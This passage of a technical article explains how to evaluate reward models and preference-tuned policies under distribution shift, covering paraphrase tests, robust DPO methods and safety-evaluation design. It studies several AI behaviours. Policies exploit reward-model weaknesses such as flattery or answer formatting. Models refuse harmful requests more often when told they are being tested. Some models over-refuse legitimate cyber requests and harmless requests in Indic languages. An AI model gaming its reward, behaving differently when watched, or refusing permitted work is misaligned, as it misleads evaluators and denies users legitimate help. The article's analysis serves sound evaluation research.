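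Their iterative experiment is closer to real use. In each round, the current policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.09% after ordinary DPO. Two rounds with the explicit reward model raised it to 13.86%, and two rounds with the implicit one raised it to 11.13%. The prompts in these rounds were also new to the reward models, so the experiment doesn't isolate response shift either, but developers who tune in rounds often face new prompts and new responses together.

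### New wording or new subject

Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same data with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference in their accuracy to wording. Suppose training takes one small step on a pair in which $y_w$ beat $y_l$. If the network's internal representations $h$ stay fixed, an explicit model's score for some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

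$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

An explicit model's score for $\bar y$ rises if the representation of $\bar y$ is more closely aligned with the preferred response's representation than with the dispreferred one's. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a similar representation, so its score rises too. An implicit model's score, by contrast, is a probability of particular tokens. Making one wording more probable makes alternative words in the same position less probable, so a paraphrase's score can fall.

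In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model had 100% accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models fell to about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

They then trained six language models on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The implicit reward models generally did worse than the explicit ones on the paraphrased and translated responses. On maths and code problems, which also change the subject, the implicit models did about as well or better. An evaluator would therefore recommend explicit reward models after testing only paraphrases and translations, but would have no reason to after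 testing only maths and code.

Lin and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern neatly, because which model did better depended on the training data as well as the kind of shift. They also tested Gemma-2B on the reasoning subset of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. The subset consists of maths and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83% on it and the implicit one 72%. After training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, the implicit model did better, with 74% to the explicit model's 62%.

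None of this shows that a policy tuned with DPO writes worse responses under a shift, because ranking accuracy is weak evidence about what a policy will write. Razin and colleagues also trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time on new graphs when used as an implicit reward model, but produced no valid routes when used as a policy. A claim about a policy therefore needs a test of the responses it writes.

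### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed prompts and responses separately and then together. They took an existing reward model and English posts with pairs of summaries, and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish.

Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, which is whether the reward model's confidence matches how often it is right. Its confidence in a pair is the larger of the two preference probabilities. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts the pairs into ten bins by confidence and averages the mismatch across bins:

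$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{confidence}_m - \mathrm{accuracy}_m\,\big|$$

$n_m$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$. Suppose a reward model is 90% confident on 60 pairs and right on 70% of them, and 60% confident on 40 other pairs and right on 55%. Its ECE is $0.6\times 20 + 0.4\times 5 = 14$ points. Calibration matters in tuning because PPO uses the size of the reward as well as the ranking, so an overconfident reward model makes the policy updates too large.

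| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Would this occur in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | Yes, this is the source |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | Sometimes, when someone wants an English summary of a foreign post |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | Rarely, unless the user asks for another language |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | Often, in any product with French, German or Spanish users |

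LeVine and colleagues conclude that the reward model is more sensitive to changes in responses than in prompts. The last row is the one that matters to most developers, and its drop of 8 points comes mainly from the summaries. But the small drop for translated posts doesn't necessarily mean that the model handles them well. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the words of the posts with random ones, accuracy fell less than they expected. A reward model that makes little use of the post will look robust to any change in it, but will also give high scores to fluent summaries of other texts.

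The labels in the translated sets come from people who compared the English originals. Machine translation can garble the better summary and leave the worse one intact, which would make the original label wrong. Raters who speak the language should check a sample of the translated pairs before anyone attributes errors to the reward model. Machine translations of English summaries may also differ from what a policy would write in French.

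LeVine and colleagues then scrambled the text by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random, with increasing probability. Light scrambling of the summaries lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. Heavy scrambling lowered confidence too, and calibration became better than on intact summaries. A reward model that is 50% confident about every pair and right half the time has an ECE of zero but can't tell better responses from worse ones, so evaluators should always report accuracy alongside ECE.

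No policy would write these scrambled summaries. LeVine and colleagues say that the perturbations don't represent any real-world shift, and that the original preference may no longer hold when most of the words are random. Scrambling is still useful for comparison because the experimenter can set the size of the change. On that scale, translation was about as disruptive as altering 15% of the words.

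### Benchmarks that reword the responses

Newer benchmarks include many such changes. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested ten of RewardBench's top reward models, and accuracy fell substantially across all model types and sizes. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

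One of the changes exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In its maths problems, the preferred response always puts the final answer in a box, and the dispreferred response always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could cut reward models' accuracy from above 95% to 73%, apparently because the models relied partly on format.

The 28 changes differ greatly in realism. A policy could easily write the paraphrases. Wu and colleagues class typing errors as naturalistic, which is reasonable for prompts, but language models rarely make such errors. Encoding the prompt with a simple cipher, or adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program, is contrived.

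Training can make an unlikely change common, however. If a box around the answer raises the score, the policy will learn to draw boxes. A benchmark that applies the same change to both responses can miss this, because both scores may rise equally. An evaluator can instead apply the change only to the dispreferred response and count how often it then outscores the preferred one. This test is still contrived, but it looks for changes that tuning would push the policy to make.

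To reduce these drops, Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat prompts, the average drop in accuracy across all the changes shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. Part of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, but accuracy on the altered pairs also rose, from 78.3% to 82.6%. When they used the two reward models to pick responses or train on them, a language-model judge preferred the results of the more robust one in up to 59% of cases, which is some evidence that robustness to rewording helps with ordinary responses too. Researchers now use the benchmark to compare training methods, as in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025).

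### Which scores predict the result of tuning?

A reward-model benchmark is useful to a developer only if reward models that score well on it also produce good policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and then directly checked whether it met this condition.

The benchmark avoids artificial errors by using only responses that models wrote. Its first part contains 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 chatbots, with votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. For the second part, four models answered questions from standard tests of knowledge, maths, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from the same model, and a program can check which are correct. The reward model therefore has to distinguish between responses that may be very similar, as it would during tuning.

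For the check, Frick and colleagues used nine popular reward models and one base policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the response a reward model ranked highest with a lower-ranked one, which served as the rejected response. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the tuned policies in blind tests, casting 12,190 votes.

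The best policy scored 1216 on the Arena's scale, against 1178 for the untuned model. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the untuned model, though within the margin of error. One of these four was the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score on its weakest prompt categories predicted them better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots overall predicted almost nothing, and scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

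With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and even that is too optimistic because the measure was picked as the best of many. Most of the tuning prompts came from the same pool of Arena conversations as the benchmark's pairs, and Arena visitors judged both, so the result may not carry over to a retailer's customers.

The check also leaves out most of the response shift. The reward models scored only responses from the untuned policy and never saw what the tuned policies wrote. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as PPO, which score new responses throughout training, may need different things from a reward model. They argue that taking 32 samples moves the responses about as far as PPO does. But picking the best of $n$ samples moves the distribution away from the original policy by a KL divergence of at most

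$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 32 samples, the KL is about 2.5. To imitate a policy that has drifted to a KL of 10, this method would need roughly 60,000 samples per prompt.

Later work suggests that the distinction matters. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 20 models, mostly to unpublished prompts from real chatbot users. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The new scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results, where the policy itself doesn't change, but predicted PPO results less well. When the reward model and the policy came from different model families, PPO could turn out much worse than the reward model's score implied. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the top-ranked reward model.

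*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for reward models that write out a verdict as text. Those trained to reason before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set but were not generally better for training a policy. The paper suggests the policy's drift as a possible explanation but says it didn't measure this. The accuracy metric may also contribute to the mismatch because it counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this is too coarse, since different mistakes by the reward model affect training differently.

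### Sampling responses from successive checkpoints

The most realistic test responses come from the policy at several points during tuning. As the policy trains, developers usually save copies of it, called checkpoints, which an evaluator can use in six steps.

1. Set aside prompts from the source distribution that no training stage has used, and give the same prompts to every checkpoint. Only the responses then change.
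2. Choose checkpoints by their distance from the reference policy rather than by training step. To estimate the KL divergence, sample responses from the checkpoint and average $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over them. Fix the distances before computing any accuracies.
3. Sample two responses per prompt from each checkpoint, with the same settings as in training. Keep every pair, since discarding those with similar rewards would remove the hard cases.
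4. Sample one response per prompt from the reference policy too, and pair it with one from each checkpoint.
5. Have people judge all the pairs in random order, without telling them which checkpoint wrote what. Two people should judge some of the pairs independently, to show how much raters agree at each distance.
6. Report the reward model's accuracy and ECE at each checkpoint, next to the best accuracy that the raters' agreement allows.

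The fourth step catches mistakes that the third can't. If every response from a late checkpoint is padded with the same flattery, a reward model that scores flattery too highly can still rank two of them correctly. The mistake shows up only when one response has the flattery and the other doesn't.

Here is how the results might look for a hypothetical assistant, with 300 prompts:

| KL from the reference policy | Reward model's accuracy within a checkpoint | Best possible accuracy | Wins over the reference, by the reward model | Wins over the reference, by people |
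|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 87% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 83% | 68% | 63% |
| 10 | 64% | 80% | 84% | 61% |

Accuracy falls by 10 points, but the best possible accuracy also falls by 7, because the policy's responses become more alike and people find them harder to rank. The last two columns are more worrying because, between a KL of 4 and 10, the reward model's estimate of the win rate rises by 16 points while the human estimate falls from 63% to 61%. With 300 prompts, that fall could be chance, so the evaluator can't conclude that the policy got worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against evaluating a policy only with the reward model used to train it, because the two estimates can diverge in this way.

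If people can't judge every checkpoint, an independent reward model or an LLM judge can screen the rest. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, how often several judges disagree, and which responses earn unusually high rewards with little support from other checks. Human raters can then concentrate on those responses, but the evaluator should report the results separately from those for the random pairs, because a sample of suspicious cases will overstate how often the reward model is wrong.

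To compare two reward models, the evaluator should tune a policy with each and take equal numbers of responses from both. Tuning a policy with a reward model brings out that model's weaknesses, so if all the test responses came from one policy, its reward model would probably look worse than it is.

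## Changing the preferences, and shifts defined by distance

When judges' preferences change, a policy can lose more comparisons even if its responses stay the same. To call this a failure, the evaluator has to say what the model should have done, which depends on why the preferences changed.

Sometimes preferences change because different people are judging. Suppose the electronics retailer launches its support assistant in a second country, where customers like more formal replies. If the prompt shows which country a customer lives in, the assistant should adapt its style. If it doesn't, the best option is a compromise weighted by how many customers want each style. Some disagreements shouldn't change the reply at all. If customers in the new country think it's fine to charge a swollen battery, the assistant should keep warning them, even though it will lose comparisons for doing so.

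The same people's preferences can also change over time. Customers who have used the assistant for a year may no longer need every step spelled out, and the retailer would want the model to adapt. They may also have come to expect flattery, but in that case the old preference is better. A model with fixed parameters can't respond to either change unless the prompt reflects it, so a test on later judgements mostly measures how long the retailer can wait before retraining.

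Preferences can also shift when the same judges apply a new criterion. If the retailer tells its agents to stop favouring replies that offer compensation, the assistant should stop offering it once its instructions include the new rule. If the assistant's instructions stay the same, a lower win rate only shows that the old and new rules conflict.

### Pairs on which the verdict changes

In all of these cases, it helps to have the old and new judges rank the same pairs. Suppose they agree on 700 of 1,000 pairs and disagree on the other 300. A reward model trained on the old judgements picks the old judges' choice on 630 of the 700 and on 225 of the 300. Its accuracy is 85.5% by the old judgements and $(630+75)/1000 = 70.5\%$ by the new ones.

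The reward model gave the same scores both times, so the whole 15-point gap comes from the 300 reversed pairs. The retailer should collect new data if those pairs are mostly about formality, but not if they're mostly about batteries. Some reversals are noise, since two people from the same country often disagree. A second panel from the old country can show how many reversals to expect without any shift.

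This comparison requires knowing who gave each judgement, which many popular preference datasets don't record. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links chatbot ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries to their answers to a survey about themselves. An evaluator can train on one group's ratings and test on another's, or weight the ratings to match a country's population. But the participants wrote their own prompts, so two groups may differ in what they asked as well as in what they liked.

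*DICES Dataset* (2023) avoids this problem because many raters from several demographic groups judged the safety of the same conversations. Its ratings measure safety rather than preferences between two responses, so they can show whether groups disagree about safety, but not which of two summaries each group would choose.

The number of people matters more than the number of judgements. Suppose 20 raters judge 50 pairs each, and a reward model's successes have a correlation of 0.1 between pairs judged by the same rater. The 1,000 judgements then carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the margin of error for an accuracy near 75% is about 7 points instead of 3. Studying drift requires the same people to judge the same pairs again months later. Having them repeat some pairs after only a few days shows how often they contradict themselves even over a short period.

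### Training against every distribution within a radius

Developers rarely know whose preferences they will face next, so some train against a whole set of possibilities. This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO):

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q:\; D(Q,P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution, $z$ is one labelled comparison, $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Training lowers the worst-case loss, which is the highest average loss under any distribution $Q$ whose distance from $P$ is at most the radius $\rho$. These distributions form a ball around $P$. If the real target distribution lies in the ball, the model's average loss on it can't exceed the worst case.

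The distance $D$ determines what the ball contains. The KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is $\sum_z Q(z)\log\big(Q(z)/P(z)\big)$, which is infinite if $Q$ includes anything that $P$ never produces. A KL ball around a training dataset therefore contains only reweightings of the comparisons in that dataset. If the dataset consists of Reddit posts, for example, no distribution in the ball includes news articles, whatever the radius. The worst reweighting gives each comparison a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$, where a smaller $\tau$ corresponds to a larger radius.

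Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn $P$ into $Q$, so a Wasserstein ball can include distributions with new examples that are close to old ones. Using it requires a way to measure how far apart two comparisons are, and there is no obvious one for text. Total variation distance is half the sum of $|Q(z)-P(z)|$, so a radius of 0.2 lets the opponent move up to a fifth of the probability anywhere.

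### Turning a population change into a radius

A radius means little until someone connects it to a change that could happen. Suppose 80% of the training judgements come from group A, on which a reward model is 90% accurate, and 20% from group B, on which it is 60% accurate. Its overall accuracy is 84%. If half the users after launch belong to each group, and the groups themselves stay the same, accuracy falls to 75%. The KL divergence of the new mixture from the old one is

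$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.22 \text{ nats}$$

(Nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural.) A developer who expects this change has a reason to choose a radius of 0.22.

The ball also contains changes that nobody expects. A population with no one from group B is at exactly the same distance, since $\log(1/0.8)$ is also 0.22, and accuracy rises to 90%. Removing any other fifth of the training comparisons also gives a population at this distance. The opponent can lower accuracy far more by adding weight to the comparisons the reward model gets wrong, whichever group they come from.

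| What the opponent can change | Radius | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The shares of the two groups | KL 0.22 | 75% |
| The weight of each comparison | KL 0.22 | 56% |
| The weight of each comparison | Total variation 0.30 | 54% |

Each radius in the table is just large enough to include the half-and-half population. In the second row's worst case, group B makes up only 30% of the population, but accuracy on it falls from 60% to 26%. It's hard to imagine users who would produce this result. The 56% figure is 19 points too low as a floor for accuracy under the expected change, and training a model against this worst case emphasizes the wrong comparisons.

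A ball over individual comparisons makes more sense when nobody knows which groups exist. Xu and colleagues say they treat the dataset as one distribution because public preference data usually mix many people's judgements, with no record of who made them.

### What four methods guard against and what their tests change

Xu and colleagues' paper is one of four that justify their shifts in similar terms but test quite different things. The others are Jian and Yang's TPO, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025), and *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

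| Work | Reason for expecting a shift | Shift in the theory | Shift in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Preferences vary by region, demographic group and culture | Any change in prompts, responses or labels within a KL or Wasserstein radius | Other objectives from the same reward model, and benchmarks |
| Mandal and colleagues | Tasks in use differ from those in the preference data | A change in prompts or comparisons within a total variation radius | Three other public datasets |
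| Jian and Yang | Groups, prompts and judgements can all change after deployment | A separate radius for each of the three | Reweighted clusters of text, synonyms, and a new mixture of emotion scores |
| Mao and colleagues | Individual users want trade-offs that are rare in training data | Preferences far from those in training | Unusual weights on helpfulness and verbosity, stated in the prompt |

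### Robust DPO

Xu and colleagues developed two versions of DPO, one for each kind of ball. KLDPO gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss. WDPO, the Wasserstein version, adds a penalty that grows when small changes to a comparison would change its loss a lot.

Their main theorems cover simple policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features. For these policies, the gap between the estimated parameters and the ones that unlimited data would give shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. At these rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The theorems don't show that the robust policy does better than DPO with any particular group of users.

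The practical algorithms are only loosely connected to a chosen radius. The approximation behind WDPO applies when the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but a difference between two countries doesn't shrink when the developer collects more data. In KLDPO, the user sets $\tau$ directly. Some runs used $\tau = 0.005$. Applied literally, the formula then gives a comparison $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times the weight of one whose loss is 0.1 lower. I can't think of a population change that would justify this setting.

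The first experiment comes closest to the preference shift named in the paper's title. Xu and colleagues used a classifier to score text for emotions and trained small GPT-2 policies on preferences that gave a weight of 0.9 to fear and 0.1 to anger. They then moved the weight towards anger in the evaluation. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the weights changed, while the robust versions stayed stable. It isn't clear that stability is desirable here, because a policy that learned the preference for fear less strongly would also do better when the evaluation gives more weight to anger.

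In the second experiment, the preferences came from pairs of objectives in a reward model called ArmoRM, such as truthfulness and complexity. The evaluation used five scores from the same reward model: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and an overall score. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five scores for all three training pairs. One pair was correctness and helpfulness, so for that pair the robust policies also did better on the objectives they had trained on. The gains therefore seem to come more from a better training recipe than from robustness to shift in particular.

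In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Llama models on ArmoRM's overall score and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, rather than on preferences. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO with $\tau = 0.01$ raised accuracy from 62% to 75% on instruction following and from 3% to 22% on maths, but lowered it from 44% to 36% on multistep reasoning.

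The 3% is suspiciously low, because Jian and Yang also tuned this model with ordinary DPO on ArmoRM's labels, and it scored 75.4% on instruction following and 19.5% on the maths benchmark. The two groups used different training setups, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, most of KLDPO's advantage on these two tests may come from an unusually weak DPO baseline.

### Robustness to new prompts

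Mandal and colleagues want a tuned model to keep its performance when the prompts change. They apply DRO with total variation distance to the reward model, PPO and DPO. For each small batch, the algorithm finds the worst weights within the radius and trains on the reweighted batch. For reward models linear in a set of features, they prove that this training comes close to the lowest possible worst-case loss.

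The experiments used reward models trained from Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback and tested on RewardBench. Two datasets with no prompts in common have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. If none of the test prompts occur in the training data, the test set therefore lies outside any ball of radius below 1, and the theorem does not cover it. The two datasets also differ in who wrote the responses and who judged them.

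| Radius | Average accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 7.3 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 44.7 ± 10.9 |

The figures are averages over five runs with their standard errors. The best average gain, 0.6 points, is about as large as its standard error, and Mandal and colleagues identified the best radius from these test results. The ball doesn't contain the test set until its radius reaches 1. At that radius, guarding against every possible distribution leaves the reward model nothing to learn, and it does no better than guessing.

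The 4.6-point gain on reasoning is more promising, though Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why DRO should help there. They also report a 23.4-point gain on one reasoning subset at a radius of 0.4, but this comes from a single run. That run was evidently lucky, since every reasoning subset scored at least 71% in it, while the average over five runs at that radius was 52%.

Robust DPO gave more consistent results. At a radius of 0.8, scores rose from 69.2 to 70.6 on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and from 61.1 to 63.5 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. They also rose from 60.9 to 64.4 on held-out data from Unified-Feedback, the source. All three gains are useful to a developer, but the gain on the source was larger than the gain on either target.

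### A separate radius for groups, prompts and labels

Jian and Yang replace the single ball with separate radii for the group shares, the prompts within each group, and the labels. The group radius corresponds to the first row of the table for groups A and B, since the opponent can only change the mixture. In that example it would be 0.30, because TPO measures group shares by total variation. A developer can therefore justify each radius separately, which is an advantage over a single ball.

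The label radius $\rho^S$ is the largest share of each pair's label probability that the opponent can flip. It adds a penalty of $\rho^S m$ to the DPO loss whenever the margin $m$, by which the policy favours the preferred response, is positive. Ordinary DPO always gains from a larger margin, but with this penalty the best margin is

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho^S}{\rho^S} \qquad \text{for } 0 < \rho^S < \tfrac12$$

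With $\rho^S = 0.05$, the best margin is about 2.9, or 95% confidence in the label. Limiting the margin this way is a sensible precaution against overconfidence, but it can't prepare a policy for people who want the opposite. If the training judges always chose the thorough answer and 80% of the new ones choose the short one, the radius would have to be at least 0.8 to cover the change. But at any radius of 0.5 or more, the best margin is zero, so the policy learns no preference.

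The tested shifts are much narrower than the ones used to justify them. The "groups" are six clusters of similar text that an algorithm found in the prompts and responses, not groups of people. The prompt shift replaces words with synonyms, and the preference shift changes a mixture of two reward functions, as in Xu and colleagues' emotion experiment. These are useful stress tests, but they provide little evidence about users in another region.

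The table shows some of the results as average accuracy in per cent.

| Model and method | Source | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TPO | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, DPO | 88.8 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
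| Llama 3.2 1B, WDPO | 87.5 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 86.7 |

WDPO beats DPO under every shift on Qwen but under none on Llama, so testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong general conclusion about how the two methods compare.

Jian and Yang also tested versions of TPO with only one of its three components. Under the preference shift on Qwen, the label component alone, which was designed for that shift, scored 83.3%, barely above DPO, while the prompt component alone scored 85.0%. DPO also did slightly better under all three shifts together than under the group shift alone. So the names of the shifts don't reliably indicate what makes them difficult.

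In another experiment, Jian and Yang flipped some of the training labels and tested on correct ones. This tests robustness to labeling errors, which the model should ignore. Under a preference shift, however, the training labels were right for the people who gave them, so good results with flipped labels are weak evidence that a model will handle new users' preferences.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

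Mao and colleagues avoid the question of correct behaviour by telling the model what the user wants. In the system prompt, they ask it to maximise a weighted sum of helpfulness and verbosity. They describe each preference as an angle $\theta$, with weights proportional to $\cos\theta$ for helpfulness and $\sin\theta$ for verbosity. At 10°, the weights are about 98 and 17, and at 45° both are about 71.

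Their method needs no retraining. It generates one response for each of five preferences at most 30° from the user's, and a reward model then picks the best of the five by the user's own weights. The idea is that the model may do better with weights closer to those in its training data. The baseline generates all five responses with the user's own weights and picks the best, so both use the same amount of computation.

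GPT-4o-mini was given the same weights as the model and compared the chosen responses. The first model in the table was trained to follow such weights. The prompts for the first two rows came from UltraFeedback, and those for the last row came from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset.

| Model | Win rate over the baseline at 10° | Win rate at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral tuned to follow stated weights | 55.1% | 69.1% |
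| Zephyr, tuned with DPO | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Mistral with SFT only | 52.1% | 94.3% |

Mao and colleagues take the rising win rate in the first row as evidence that the baseline gets worse on unfamiliar preferences, but the win rate would also rise if the other method got better. Their theorem doesn't settle this, because they assume that nearby preferences give better responses and then prove that choosing among better responses gives a better result. The proof also requires more than the higher average score they assume, because the score of the best of five responses also depends on how much the scores vary.

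For the other two models, the angle doesn't measure distance from training preferences, because neither was trained on stated weights. The striking 94.3% may reflect how an ordinary chat model reacts to an odd instruction. The choice of angles also fits poorly with the paper's motivation of serving individual needs. All eight tested preferences, from 10° to 45°, reward longer answers, but many users want shorter ones, which would require a negative weight on verbosity.

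### A test with real groups of people

All four papers mention differences between people or changes in what they want, but none deliberately tests one group of people against another. A developer could run such a test by tuning one policy with ordinary DPO and another with a robust method, both on judgements from one country's raters. Raters from that country and from a second country would then compare the two policies' responses to the same prompts. If the developer expects users from both countries after launch, the expected shares determine the radius, and the two panels' verdicts can be weighted by the same shares.

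The comparison should also include DPO with stronger regularisation, such as a larger $\beta$ or earlier stopping, tuned only on source data. Several robust methods improved results even without a shift, and ordinary regularisation might have done the same. If the robust policy beats the more strongly regularised DPO policy by more in the second country than in the first, that is evidence of robustness to the change of judges.

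## Choosing shifts for safety evaluations

Win rates are suited to measuring quality, because a slightly worse answer does about the same harm wherever it occurs, but some safety failures do far more harm than others. Suppose the electronics retailer lets its support assistant issue refunds and change delivery addresses. If one chat in a thousand ends with a parcel going to a thief, the win rate falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and a test on 200 chats would probably include no such case.

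Detecting rare failures takes far more test cases than estimating a win rate. If an evaluator tests $n$ independent cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about $3/n$, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none. For example, a model that handles 200 test refunds correctly could still have a failure rate of 1.5%, which would mean 60 wrong refunds in a month with 4,000 refunds.

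Some users also try to cause failures. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The most costly uses may also be missing from the tuning data. The retailer's agents compared written replies, so none of them judged a refund. Requests that make up 0.1% of traffic can account for most of the money lost, so frequency is a poor guide to which safety shifts matter.

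### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the model responds harmfully to prompt $x$, $q(x)$ the prompt's share of ordinary traffic, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of prompts an attacker could find. Ordinary users experience an average, and a successful attacker finds something close to a maximum:

$$F_{\text{use}} = \sum_x q(x)\,f(x), \qquad F_{\text{attack}} = \max_{x\in\mathcal{A}} f(x)$$

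Suppose assistant A fails 0.1% of the time whatever the prompt. Assistant B always fails on one odd phrasing, which appears in 0.01% of ordinary requests, and never fails otherwise. In ordinary use, B fails a tenth as often as A. But an attacker who knows the phrasing can make B fail every time, and needs about 1,000 attempts to make A fail.

Results on selected prompts can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", which are real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked whether these prompts at least predict the direction of change from one GPT-5 model to the next. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of misbehaviour in production had changed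 by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of them, about as often as guessing would. Prompts written by attackers are presumably even less like ordinary traffic.

A new model can also improve on some safety measures and get worse on others. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 and takes fewer risky actions on its own initiative, but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts (the instructions a developer gives before a conversation starts). Evaluators should therefore report the ordinary failure rate separately from the adversarial result. They should describe the traffic used to measure the ordinary rate and state how long the attackers tried in the adversarial test.

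### New topics, new languages and longer conversations

A new kind of harm is the simplest ordinary shift to construct, since the evaluator only has to leave one category out of the safety data. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, test transfer from cybercrime prompts to prompts about violence. The test should also include harmless requests on the same topic, because a model that refuses everything would pass on the harmful ones. Anthropic found that on cyber-related tests in its coding product, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

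Language is easier to isolate than topic, because translation keeps the request the same. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indic languages. The models refused harmful requests slightly less often in the Indic languages, by roughly 4 points judging from the published changes. When the researchers added a note saying that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 points in the Indic languages and 10.6 in English, and the difference disappeared. An evaluator whose tests are obviously tests could therefore miss the language gap.

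The note also raised refusals of harmless Indic requests from 6.9% to 11.3%. These results are averages over models that varied, and Gemma 3 27B already refused more than 91% of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada without the note. Claude Opus translated the harmful requests, and native speakers checked only a small sample, so part of the language gap could come from translations that blurred the harmful intent.

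Long conversations can lead to harm through steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI argues that safety tests should match real deployments in length as well as content, and that evaluators should consider where a sequence of actions is leading. After incidents with a long-running model, the company built tests from the observed failures, and it reports that improving the model's performance on those tests also made it safer in production. So tests built from past failures can help developers fix a problem, even if they predict failure rates poorly.

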